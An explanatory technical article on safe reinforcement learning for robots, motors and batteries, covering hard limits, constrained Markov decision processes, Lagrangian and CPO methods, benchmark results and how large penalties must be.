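# Hard limits in reinforcement learning: how agents learn battery and actuator limits or have them enforced

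## Reinforcement learning and the limits of batteries and motors

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and observing the results. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, centres its definition on trial-and-error interaction with a changing environment. Engineers have since applied the method to robot arms, electric motors, drones and power grids.

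Machines like these have hard limits, which must hold at every time step of every run and not just on average. A battery's charge must not fall below a certain level, and a motor must not get hot enough to damage itself. These limits conflict with learning by trial and error, because an agent learns which actions are bad mostly by taking them, and breaking a hard limit even once is a failure.

### How an agent learns

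An example is a small delivery robot with electric motors and a 500 Wh battery. Its state of charge (the energy left, as a percentage of capacity) must never drop below 20%. The robot's state is everything that affects what happens next, such as its position, speed, motor temperature and charge. An action is a command, such as a torque for each motor. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and is usually a neural network. After every action the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the step, such as one point for each metre towards the delivery address. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process.

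The agent tries to maximise the discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead the agent looks. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a rule of thumb of 1/(1 − γ) steps, so γ = 0.95 with a step of 0.1 seconds gives about two seconds. That may be enough to keep a robot upright, but it is far too short for a battery that runs down over an hour or two. A penalty one hour away is 36,000 steps ahead, so it is multiplied by 0.95 raised to the power of 36,000, which is effectively zero.

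Policy gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the expected return. They estimate that direction from a limited number of runs, so the estimate is noisy. Actor-critic methods reduce this noise with a critic, which is a learned estimate of the expected return from a given state, or from a given action in that state. Exploration means taking actions other than the one that currently looks best. The agent might pick a random action 5% of the time, or add a little random noise to every motor command.

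The agent maximises an expected sum of rewards, which doesn't rule out any state, so a run that breaks a limit can still have a high sum. In *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) give the example of a self-driving car that earns more reward by driving faster, which also raises its risk of collision.

### Limits on commands, states and rates of change

The simplest limits apply to the command itself, such as a limit on torque, voltage or charging power. Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* gives maximum torques for one seven-jointed research arm of 87 Nm for each of the first four joints and 12 Nm for each of the other three. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Specifications* lists 7 A as the highest charging current for the four-legged robot Spot. A command that exceeds such a limit is easy to catch because its value can be checked before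 anything moves, and many controllers reduce it to the maximum.

Limits on the state are harder to handle because the agent controls charge, speed and temperature only indirectly. Its commands affect them through physics, sometimes with a long delay, and a sensor shows a violation only after it has happened. The limit on one part of the state can also depend on another part. The first joint of the Franka arm may turn at up to 2.62 radians per second when it is far from the ends of its range, but the company's formula allows only about 0.44 radians per second when the joint is 0.1 radians from its end stop and moving towards it, because the arm needs room to brake.

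Traue, Book and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Reinforcement Learning Environment Toolbox for Intelligent Electric Motor Control*, distinguish the nominal values within which a motor normally runs from its wider technical limits. Their simulator sets the technical limit by multiplying the nominal value by a safety margin. Above the technical limit, excess heat may damage the motor.

Other limits restrict how fast a quantity may change. The Franka arm's torque may change by at most 1,000 Nm per second, so going from zero to the full 87 Nm takes at least 87 milliseconds. Franka Robotics also limits acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. SEW-Eurodrive's *Joints / additional joint axes*, a page from a drive maker's manual, explains that limiting jerk during an emergency stop prevents impacts and damage to mechanical parts. Franka Robotics warns people who write their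 own controllers that non-smooth commands can trigger errors or even make the arm unstable. Exploration with noise drawn independently at every step produces such commands. A rate limit also makes the permitted command depend on the previous one, so the agent can learn the limit only if the state includes the previous command.

### What a violation costs

Exceeding a limit often triggers a shutdown that protects the hardware but causes the task to fail. The Franka arm immediately aborts its motion when a command violates any condition the manufacturer classes as necessary, and SEW-Eurodrive's drives enter a fault state when a joint leaves its permitted range.

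Other limits guard against wear. A single deep discharge may do a battery no visible harm, yet deep cycles age it faster than shallow ones that deliver the same energy. Safarzadeh Ravajiri, Drgoňa and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Battery Dispatch with Exact Rainflow Degradation via Mixed-Integer Differentiable Predictive Control*, model the fraction of capacity lost in one cycle as

$$\Phi(\delta) = 5.24 \times 10^{-4}\,\delta^{2.03}$$

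where δ is the depth of the cycle as a fraction of capacity. The constants belong to one lithium-ion chemistry. On this curve one cycle of 50% does slightly more than twice the damage of two cycles of 25%. For the delivery robot, stopping at 20% instead of running flat gives up a fifth of the energy in each charge and reduces the wear per cycle by about 36%.

A drone crashes if its battery runs out in the air, so the autopilot software PX4 responds in stages as the charge falls. PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)* lists three battery thresholds. The first triggers a warning, the second sends the drone home, and the third makes it land immediately.

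### Keeping account of the charge

Safarzadeh Ravajiri and colleagues schedule household batteries in steps of 15 minutes, with a cap on power and the charge held between 10% and 90% of capacity. They track the stored energy from one step to the next. With the state of charge as a percentage, their recursion becomes

$$\mathrm{SoC}_{t+1} = \mathrm{SoC}_t + \frac{100}{E}\left(\eta_{\mathrm{ch}}\,p^{\mathrm{ch}}_t - \frac{p^{\mathrm{dis}}_t}{\eta_{\mathrm{dis}}}\right)\Delta t$$

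Here E is the capacity in watt-hours, Δt is the length of a step in hours, and the two powers p are what the charger supplies and what the load receives, in watts. At least one of them is zero in any step because the battery cannot charge and discharge at once. The efficiencies η are fractions below 1. The equation multiplies the charging power by its efficiency because the battery stores only part of the energy supplied, and divides the discharging power by its efficiency because the battery releases more energy than the load receives.

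Suppose the delivery robot draws 200 W for 15 minutes and its battery discharges at 95% efficiency. The motors and electronics receive 200 × 0.25 = 50 Wh. The battery loses 50 / 0.95, or about 52.6 Wh, which is 10.5% of its 500 Wh capacity. Leaving out the efficiency would give 10%. This error adds up over a long run, and it is unsafe because it always overestimates the remaining charge.

Starting from 80%, the robot can keep up this load for five such periods, after which it has 27.4% left. A sixth would take it to 16.8%, below the floor. What it can still afford in that sixth period is 7.4 points, or 36.8 Wh from the battery, which comes to 140 W at the load. So the floor, a limit on the state, has turned into a limit on the command, and the recursion says exactly what that limit is. (It does not say how the robot gets to a charger on 140 W.)

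These figures are ordinary for a mobile robot. Boston Dynamics lists a 564 Wh battery and a typical runtime of about 90 minutes for its Spot robot, which implies an average draw of up to roughly 375 W.

### What happens when agents practise near a limit

Traue and colleagues trained ten agents in their simulator to make a direct-current motor follow a changing target speed. Each agent trained for 7.5 million steps of 0.1 milliseconds, or 12.5 minutes of simulated time. Whenever a motor exceeded a limit, the simulator ended the run and gave the agent the lowest possible reward. The agents learned to follow the target speed, and their mean error fell from 0.25 to about 0.06 on a normalised scale. However, they did not learn to stay within the limits, which they broke at a nearly constant rate throughout training.

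Traue and colleagues suspect that exploration noise pushes the current over the limit. Fast control requires the highest current allowed, so a good policy operates very close to the limit, where a small random addition can exceed it. If they are right, the agent gets closer to the limit as it improves at the task. The 2019 experiment used one algorithm with a small network, so it does not show how often a modern agent would fail.

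Newer results are better but uneven. *SB-TRPO* (2025) compares several learning methods on simulated bodies, some of which have to keep to a speed limit. On a hopping robot, two common methods that weigh violations against reward with an adjustable multiplier reached safety probabilities of about 0.6, while the paper's own method and an older one, constrained policy optimisation, both reached 1.0. On a swimming robot, the two common methods reached 0.57 and 0.33. The new method reached 0.98 with an average reward of 48. Constrained policy optimisation reached 0.99, but its average reward was −3.8, which shows that an agent can be very safe while achieving nothing. Even a safety probability of 0.99 per run would mean a violation in one of every hundred runs, which is not a hard limit in the sense used here.

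Hard limits can also give the agent too little to learn from. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026), which concerns switching connections in a power network, points out that a violated voltage or line limit yields only a yes-or-no answer. The agent learns that the action broke the limit, but not by how much or which change would have helped. The paper replaces the hard limits with a graded penalty, which gives the agent more to learn from but discourages violations instead of forbidding them.

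### Three things to settle before choosing a method

An agent can only be kept within a limit if someone knows what the limit is. The robot's owner chose its 20% battery minimum, and the manual gives the speed limit of each joint. But if nobody has measured the speed at which the robot starts to slip on a wet floor, the agent has to estimate that limit as well as respect it.

The dynamics, meaning how actions change the state, may also be known or unknown. There is an equation for the charge. For other quantities there may only be a simulator that returns the next state without showing its equations, or a set of recordings from which to learn a model. Zhao and colleagues sort methods by what is known about the dynamics and find that every formal guarantee depends on some prior knowledge of this kind. An exact model can support a firm guarantee, though often only for a narrow class of machines,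 while a model learned from data tends to support a weaker, probabilistic one.

Finally, a robot may have to stay safe throughout training or only afterwards. If it trains in a simulator, it can drain its simulated battery repeatedly, and only the final policy has to keep the limit. If it trains on the real battery, every policy has to keep the limit, including the first, before the robot has learned anything. Zhao and colleagues describe the trade-off. Methods that aim for safety only after training let the agent visit unsafe states, which helps it find better policies, but they usually lack a formal guarantee. Methods that are safe throughout need more prior knowledge and confine the agent to a smaller region, where it may never discover the best behaviour.

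### Learned limits and enforced limits

A learned limit exists only in the parameters of the policy. The robot keeps its battery above 20% because training has made the actions that lead below 20% unlikely. Agents learn such limits from penalties or from a cap on their total violations. An enforced limit does not depend on what the agent has learned, because a separate mechanism checks each command on its way to the motors and blocks or changes it if necessary. Franka Robotics' control software, for example, includes functions that alter a user's commands to conform to the arm's limits. These functions work the same way whether the commands come from a trained policy or from one that has just started learning.

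*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes the same division in the research literature. Methods that treat safety as a soft constraint typically assure it only on average or once training has converged. Hard guarantees usually come from safety filters, which change any action that would take the machine out of its safe set. This set contains the states from which the machine can stay within every limit indefinitely.

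Training on demonstrations that respect a limit may not be enough to make a model respect it. Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ActSafeGuard*, trained two large robot-control models on demonstrations that never left a set of joint-position limits. Without enforcement, the models stayed within those limits in only 51% and 23% of steps on the same four tasks. Adding a layer that scales back any update that would cross a limit raised both figures to 100%. The first model's success rate rose from 75% to 80%, while the second's fell from 83% to 82%.

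The percentages show that a policy trained only on permitted behaviour can still stray outside it. They do not measure how often a learned policy would run a joint into its physical stop, because Ma and colleagues took the limits from the smallest and largest values in the demonstrations, so even a tiny overshoot counted as a violation. The models also learned by imitation, not reinforcement, which limits what the results show about reinforcement learning.

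Enforcing limits requires an accurate model and tends to make the machine overcautious, according to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025). According to the review, enforcement is still worthwhile where a single violation would be catastrophic, such as a collision, but softer treatment of limits is acceptable in simulation or for a small overshoot in speed that the machine can recover from.

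Some enforced limits can be overridden. Inspired Flight Technologies' *Emergency Low Battery* describes a drone that starts to land wherever it is when its battery reaches 5%, in both manual and automated flight. The pilot can switch it out of the landing, and the failsafe then does not trigger again.

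## Constrained Markov decision processes: budgets and limits at every step

One of the most popular ways to teach an agent a limit is to count its violations separately from its reward and cap the count. At every step, the agent receives a reward and a cost. For a speed limit, the cost can be 1 when the robot is too fast and 0 otherwise, so the total cost of a run is the number of steps spent speeding.

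A constrained Markov decision process is a Markov decision process with one or more costs of this kind, each with its own cost budget. The standard reference is a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, state the problem as

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_i}(\pi) \le d_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, m$$

Here J_R(π) is the expected discounted return of the policy π, and d_i is the budget for the i-th of the m costs. The expected total of that cost is discounted in the same way as the return:

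$$J_{C_i}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[c_{i,0} + \gamma\,c_{i,1} + \gamma^2\,c_{i,2} + \dots\bigr]$$

where c_{i,t} is the cost at step t. The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over all the runs that the policy could produce.

Energy seems to fit this form well. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose total consumption before it reaches a charger must stay below what its battery holds. For the delivery robot, the cost would be the energy used in each step, and the budget would be the 400 Wh it can use between a full battery and its 20% floor.

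Discounting, though, makes late violations count for very little. In the experiments below, the budget applies to the undiscounted total for each episode, meaning one run from start to reset.

Linear programming finds the best policy if the problem is small and every transition probability is known, but training a neural network to control a robot requires an approximate method.

### The Lagrangian method

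The Lagrangian method puts a price on cost. It combines the two objectives in a single score,

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

and looks for the policy that makes this score as high as possible and the multiplier λ ≥ 0 that makes it as low as possible. When the policy is over budget, a higher λ lowers the score, so the pressure to cut cost grows. When it is under budget, λ falls towards zero and reward counts for more.

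Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and average their total cost.
2. Improve the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, using r − λc as the reward.
3. Update the multiplier with a learning rate α:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda_k + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\bigr)$$

The second step needs no special algorithm. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) point out in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the return of a weighted sum of reward and cost is the weighted sum of their returns, as long as both use the same discount factor.

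Suppose the budget is 25 speeding steps per episode, α is 0.01 and λ starts at 0. If the agent speeds in 65 steps per episode, each update raises λ by 0.4, so λ reaches 1.2 after three updates. If speeding earns one extra point of reward per step, the penalty of 1.2 per step now exceeds that gain, and the agent slows down. If it then speeds in only 5 steps per episode, each update lowers λ by 0.2. After two updates, λ is 0.8, and the extra reward for speeding exceeds the penalty again.

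A fixed penalty would avoid this swing, but someone would have to guess its size. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone. With a fixed penalty of 1, the robot incurred very high constraint costs, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

However, the adjustable multiplier reacts late. The same robot stayed roughly within its budget until about the 350th update, when it learned to run and its cost shot up faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept a simpler robot within budget from the beginning, but could cut its reward substantially. Even in theory, only the policy at the end of training has to satisfy the constraint.

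Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, add that the method gives no warning near the budget, because the penalty appears only after the policy has exceeded it. They subtract a barrier term that grows as the policy approaches the budget. If g = J_C − d is negative, the term is

$$\varphi(g) = -\frac{1}{\tau}\log(-g) \quad \text{for } g \le -\frac{1}{\tau^2}$$

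and from there it continues as a straight line. Its slope acts as the multiplier. With τ = 10, the slope is 0.1 when the policy is one unit of cost under budget and 1 when it is a tenth of a unit under. It reaches its maximum of 10 a hundredth of a unit before the budget. So the pressure starts early, although it still acts on the expected cost and not on any single run.

Another remedy, from control engineering, is to use a PID controller. The basic update is an integral controller, since it adds up past excesses. A PID controller also reacts to the current excess and to how fast it is changing. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, a collection of simulated tasks for testing safe reinforcement learning, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that the PID version spent less of its training far above the budget than the basic update did and earned similar rewards.

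### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization, or CPO, tries to keep every policy within budget during training, including the intermediate ones. It does so by taking small steps and predicting the cost of each step before taking it. From the current policy π_k, it looks for a new policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[A_R(s,a)\bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[A_C(s,a)\bigr]}{1-\gamma} \le d, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta$$

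The advantage A_R is how much more reward an action brings than the current policy's average in the same state, and A_C is the same quantity for cost. The averages use states that the current policy visited and actions that the new policy would take there, so the agent can estimate them from runs it already has. These estimates are reliable only for a policy similar to the current one, so the last condition limits the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The policies that satisfy this condition form the trust region.

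In each update, the algorithm collects runs and estimates how reward and cost change with the policy's parameters. It treats both changes as linear and the divergence as quadratic, which leaves a small optimisation problem that it can solve quickly. Solving this problem gives a new multiplier, which has no lag because it isn't carried over from the previous update. The algorithm then shortens the step, if necessary, until the estimates from the collected runs satisfy the constraints. If no policy in the trust region is within budget, it ignores reward for that update and only reduces cost.

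Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how far one exact update can overshoot:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where ε is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, of the new policy's actions in any state. With the settings that Ji and colleagues use, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the second term comes to about 1,400ε. A cost of at most 1 per step has a discounted total of at most 100, so the bound rules out nothing unless ε is below about 0.07. The practical algorithm also adds errors from sampling and from the linear approximation.

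CPO did better in experiments than this bound suggests. Achiam and colleagues tested it on simulated robots that ran in circles or collected apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the budget for most of training, while a Lagrangian method often overshot or undershot it before settling. To allow for the remaining error, the researchers added a safety margin to the cost, equal to the estimated probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps.

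### Why a budget is not a hard limit

Even a perfect version of either method would only keep the average cost within budget. Take episodes of 1,000 steps and a budget of 25. One policy exceeds the speed limit in 25 steps of every episode. Another keeps to the limit in 39 episodes out of 40 and exceeds it in all 1,000 steps of the remaining one. Their expected costs are equal:

$$1 \times 25 = \tfrac{1}{40} \times 1000 = 25$$

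Both policies are acceptable under the budget, and both break a hard limit.

Optimisation can produce the second policy. Suppose the delivery robot can choose between a fast route, on which it speeds all the way, and a slow route, on which it never speeds. If the fast route earns more reward, the best policy within a budget of 25 takes it with probability 1/40.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) works through a similar case. Each move to the left brings one point of reward and one unit of damage, and a move to the right stops both. If the damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right. If only the expected damage must stay within 5, an optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. This policy earns the same average reward, but one run in six has no damage, and about 16% of runs have ten units or more.

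The same thing can happen with the robot's energy budget. If half its trips use 300 Wh and half use 500 Wh, the average is 400 Wh, but the battery is flat at the end of each 500 Wh trip.

Agents use the budget they are given. *SB-TRPO* trained several methods on the swimming robot with budgets of zero and 15. With the larger budget, the share of episodes without speeding fell from 99% to about 0.1% for CPO and from 33% to zero for a Lagrangian method. The extra speeding did not substantially increase reward.

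### A budget of zero

Mathematically, setting the budget to zero solves the problem. Costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if the probability of any cost is zero. However, it is hard to find a policy that achieves this.

The usual convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods assume that some policy is strictly within budget, which mathematicians call Slater's condition. They need it to show that the right multiplier is not infinitely large. If a policy π̄ has a cost below d, the best multiplier λ* satisfies

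$$\lambda^* \le \frac{J_R(\pi^*) - J_R(\bar\pi)}{d - J_C(\bar\pi)}$$

where π* is the best policy within budget. Suppose the budget is 25 and a slow robot speeds in only 5 steps per episode while earning 100 points less than the best one. The multiplier then never needs to exceed 100/20 = 5. With a budget of zero, no policy can have a lower cost than the budget, so the denominator is never positive and the bound disappears. A finite multiplier may still exist, and for a finite problem that linear programming can solve it does, but these proofs no longer say how large it is or that training will find it.

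As *SB-TRPO* points out, the multiplier can now only rise, because the measured cost is never below zero. Every violation in training, including those caused by exploration noise, raises it permanently. If the multiplier starts low, the agent may stay unsafe for a long time, but if it starts high, the agent may become too cautious to ever learn the task.

CPO has a different problem with a budget of zero. Until it finds a policy with no violations, it keeps falling back on updates that ignore reward. *SB-TRPO* gives a two-state example that amounts to a robot that can enter a corridor and then act safely or unsafely inside. The robot earns its reward only by entering and acting safely. As long as it might act unsafely inside, entering more often raises the expected cost, so CPO never makes entering more likely. If the robot starts out entering half the time, it can never earn more than half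 the possible reward.

At each update, the paper's own method requires only a fixed share of the cost reduction possible within the trust region, 75% in the main experiments, and uses the remaining freedom to raise reward. For finite problems and exact updates, the paper proves that this converges to the lowest possible cost and to the best reward among policies with that cost. The neural network version has only a weaker guarantee about sufficiently small steps.

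### Stricter constraints

Other formulations specify more directly what an agent may do during a run. Wachi and colleagues collect seven from the literature. One, which they call a "state constraint", is still a budget because it caps the expected number of visits to unsafe states. It is therefore much weaker than a state-wise constraint, which applies to each state visited.

The table lists the main formulations for the speed limit and applies them to the two policies with an expected cost of 25. In each formulation, c_t is 1 if the robot is speeding at step t.

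| Constraint | Formula | 25 steps in every episode | 1,000 steps in one episode of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t c_t] \le 25$ | allowed | allowed |
| Expected cost per step | $\mathbb{E}[c_t] \le 0.025$ for every t | allowed only if each step is equally likely to be one of the 25 | allowed |
| Chance constraint | $\mathbb{P}[c_t > 0 \text{ for some } t] \le 0.025$ | forbidden | allowed |
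| Total cost with probability one | $\mathbb{P}[\sum_t c_t \le 25] = 1$ | allowed | forbidden |
| No cost at any step, with probability one | $\mathbb{P}[c_t = 0 \text{ for every } t] = 1$ | forbidden | forbidden |

The last row is the hard limit, and any policy that satisfies it satisfies all the others. A chance constraint of 0.025 implies an expected cost of at most 0.025 at each step, which implies an expected total of at most 25. A cap on the total that holds with probability one also implies that expected total. The cap neither implies the chance constraint nor follows from it, because it limits the total cost of each run rather than the share of runs that violate the limit.

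A limit on expected cost per step can sound stricter than it is. If a robot has an independent 0.1% chance of speeding at each of 1,000 steps, it will speed at some point in about 63% of its runs. A chance constraint covers the whole run, requiring the robot to stay in permitted states throughout with a probability of at least 1 − δ. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on humanoid and flying robots, considers constraints of this type.

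Chance constraints are hard to optimise directly. According to Wachi and colleagues, most work relies on approximations or strong assumptions, such as known linear dynamics. One approximation uses the fact that the probability of at least one violation is never greater than the expected number of violations:

$$\mathbb{P}[c_t > 0 \text{ for some } t] \le \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t c_t\Bigr]$$

An ordinary budget of 0.025 therefore guarantees the chance constraint in the table. But it can be far too strict, because the policy that speeds throughout one episode in 40 also satisfies the chance constraint, with an expected cost a thousand times the budget.

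For a battery that does not recharge during the task, a cap on total energy use that holds with probability one is already a hard limit. Energy use only accumulates, so if the total never passes 400 Wh, the charge never drops below 20% at any step. *Saute RL* (2022) handles such caps by adding the remaining budget to the state, so that the agent can become more careful as the budget runs out. A robot that can read its state of charge already has the remaining budget in its state. The method's theory uses an infinite penalty for exceeding the budget, but its implementation uses a large finite one, which is usually a good approximation but not in every setting.

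A speed limit needs the formulation in the last row of the table, because driving slowly for an hour does not make up for a moment of speeding. The limit can also vary from step to step, for example along a road or near a robot arm's end stop. Wachi and colleagues include a version with a separate threshold for each step. All of these probabilities depend on the model of the robot and its surroundings. If the model leaves out a steep hill, a policy that is safe with probability one in the model can still exceed the speed limit there.

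### What "zero violation" means

A paper that promises "zero violation" may mean something weaker than the hard limit. Theory papers on constrained Markov decision processes often add up how far each policy in training was over or under budget:

$$V(K) = \max\Bigl(0,\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl(J_C(\pi_k) - d\bigr)\Bigr)$$

where π_k is the policy used in episode k. In this sum, later savings cancel earlier excesses. Suppose the budget is 25 and the agent's expected cost is 60 for the first 100 episodes, which puts it 3,500 over. If the expected cost is 20 for the next 700 episodes, it saves 3,500. After 800 episodes the violation is zero, although every one of the first 100 policies was over budget. Some algorithms arrange this deliberately by training against a slightly smaller budget, and their guarantee holds only when K is large enough.

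A stricter definition adds up only the amounts over budget, so policies under budget can't offset those over it. A result of zero means that every policy was within budget from the first episode. But J_C is still an average over runs, and an agent with a budget of 25 can have zero violation in this sense while speeding in every episode.

When a robot learns on its own hardware, the safety guarantee has to cover every step of every training run. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies constraints that must hold with probability one even during training. *SB-TRPO*, by contrast, is designed for zero cost only in the finished policy and assumes that training happens in simulation or another setting where violations do no harm.

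### Speed limits in Safety-Gymnasium

The usual test for a learned speed limit is the set of velocity tasks in *Safety-Gymnasium*. A simulated robot earns more reward the faster it moves, but it incurs a cost of 1 at every step in which its speed exceeds a threshold, however large the excess. The threshold is half the speed an agent reached when trained without a limit. It is 3.2096 metres per second for HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner, and 2.6222 for Ant, a four-legged robot.

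The usual budget is 25 per episode, or 2.5% of a 1,000-step episode. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) still uses it for four of these robots, and *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) uses it for navigation tasks. *CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark, varies the threshold instead, setting speed limits at 100%, 75% and 50% of a baseline speed.

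Ji and colleagues published the following scores for a budget of 25. PPO is a common policy gradient method, run here without a limit. PPO-Lagrangian is PPO with a multiplier added. Each cell gives the average reward and then the average cost per episode.

| Robot | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,900 / 944 | 3,222 / 5.4 | 3,117 / 14.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,014 / 933 | 3,025 / 0.0 | 2,738 / 5.7 |
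| Hopper | 2,378 / 543 | 1,348 / 22.3 | 1,713 / 12.1 |
| Humanoid | 9,118 / 960 | 6,587 / 19.0 | 6,486 / 0.2 |
| Swimmer | 121 / 171 | 68 / 27.7 | 61 / 20.5 |
| Walker2d | 6,312 / 900 | 2,757 / 4.9 | 2,441 / 20.2 |

According to the paper's calculations, PPO-Lagrangian cuts cost by 98% and reward by 45% compared with PPO. Much of the lost reward is due to the limit itself, because a robot that may only go half as fast cannot earn the full reward for speed. The methods also differ in reliability. TRPO-Lagrangian, another Lagrangian method, averaged a cost of 59.9 on Humanoid, more than twice the budget.

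The 0.0 for HalfCheetah shows that a method can reach zero average cost even when the budget allows 25. The result comes from ten evaluation rounds over a few training seeds, which is too little data to show that the limit always holds. A policy that speeds in one episode out of ten would still have about a 4% chance of completing 30 episodes in a row without speeding.

*SB-TRPO* (2025) provides newer results with a budget of zero. The table again gives reward and then cost, averaged over the last 50 episodes of five training runs. CUP and P3O are other methods for constrained problems.

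| Method | Hopper | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 860 / 0.0003 | 49 / 0.87 |
| CPO | 880 / 0.0 | −3.8 / 0.016 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 890 / 2.9 | 40 / 6.5 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 160 / 2.1 | 21 / 6.3 |
| CUP | 1,400 / 0.43 | 38 / 0.14 |
| P3O | 110 / 0.028 | 110 / 0.22 |

CPO reached zero cost on Hopper, with about the same reward as SB-TRPO. No method reached zero cost on Swimmer. CPO came closest, but its robot sometimes swam backwards or stayed where it was. P3O got the highest reward on Swimmer, with a cost of 0.22, but its reward on Hopper was only 110, so a method's result on one robot does not predict its result on the other.

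The Swimmer column also shows that average cost can be misleading. CUP has a lower cost than SB-TRPO, 0.14 against 0.87, but it broke the speed limit in about 10% of episodes, while SB-TRPO broke it in about 2%. Dividing cost by frequency gives one or two speeding steps in each of CUP's violating episodes and more than 40 in each of SB-TRPO's. Which algorithm is better depends on whether even a brief violation does damage.

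CPO had no speed violations on Hopper in 250 episodes. A policy that breaks the speed limit in 1.2% of episodes would still have about a 5% chance of the same result, so CPO's true violation rate could be roughly 1 in 100 episodes. *SB-TRPO* recommends adding safeguards when deploying a policy trained with its method. *ProSh* (2025) tests a policy combined with one such safeguard, a learned safety filter, on HalfCheetah and Hopper.

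## Penalties and early termination for crossing a limit

The two simplest ways to teach an agent a limit are to subtract a fixed penalty from its reward when it breaks the limit, and to end the episode at that point so it earns no more reward. Both work with any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, without a cost budget or the changing multiplier of the Lagrangian method. But if the penalty is too small, the agent can learn to break the limit on purpose.

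### How large the penalty must be

Ending an episode works as a penalty only if the agent would have gained reward by continuing. In gym-electric-motor, the motor simulator by Traue and colleagues, one available reward is the negative of the gap between the motor's actual and target speed, scaled so that each step scores between −1 and 0. Breaking a limit ends the episode and stops the agent from losing more points, so without a separate penalty, the agent does best by breaking a limit at once.

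To prevent this, the penalty must be at least as large as the worst possible loss from continuing, which is −1 at every step for ever:

$$-1 - \gamma - \gamma^2 - \dots = -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, the sum is −100, so a penalty of 100 ensures that an agent never gains by breaking a limit when it could have continued. Traue and colleagues offer this value as an option in their simulator. The penalty grows with the discount factor, reaching 1,000 at 0.999.

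A smaller penalty may still work if the agent is already good enough. An agent with an average error of 0.25 per step has an expected return of about −25 if it continues, so quitting is better if the penalty is only 10. Once its error falls to 0.06, its expected return from continuing is about −6, which is better than quitting. A penalty of 10 would therefore be enough for a trained agent but not for an untrained one, which might never run the motor long enough to improve.

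Another solution is to add 1 to every reward, so that each step scores between 0 and 1. If episodes never ended early, this would raise every policy's return by the same amount and leave their ranking unchanged. With early termination, an agent that breaks a limit loses the rewards it could have collected in the remaining steps. According to Traue and colleagues, a reward of zero at the violation is then a sufficient penalty, because the agent cannot do worse. The ten agents in their experiment had a shifted reward of this kind but still did not learn to stay within the limits.

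Both rules compare breaking the limit now with continuing, but the decision that leads to the violation often comes earlier. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step by driving down a steep ramp, and after the first step its brakes can no longer stop it from exceeding its speed limit 20 steps later. On a level route it would earn 0.1 points per step forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, the ramp is worth 18.2 points and the level route 10, so the agent takes the ramp even though the violation ends the episode. The penalty would have to exceed 10 points for the agent to choose the level route, which is more than the 8.2-point difference because the penalty is discounted over 20 steps.

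### When a finite penalty is enough

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, worked out how large a penalty has to be in general. They consider a machine whose next state depends only on its current state and action, with no randomness. Breaking the limit ends the run and costs a penalty p. Outside the safe set a violation is unavoidable by definition, and they assume that it always comes within some fixed number of steps, T. They prove that every optimal policy then keeps the limit from any state in the safe set, provided that p is greater than

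$$p^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left[R_{\mathrm{out}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\mathrm{leave}} - R_{\mathrm{stay}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right]$$

Here R_out is the highest reward for any step outside the safe set, R_leave is the highest reward for an action that leaves the safe set or stays outside it, and R_stay is the lowest reward for an action that stays inside. V_min is the return of the best safe policy from the worst starting state in the safe set.

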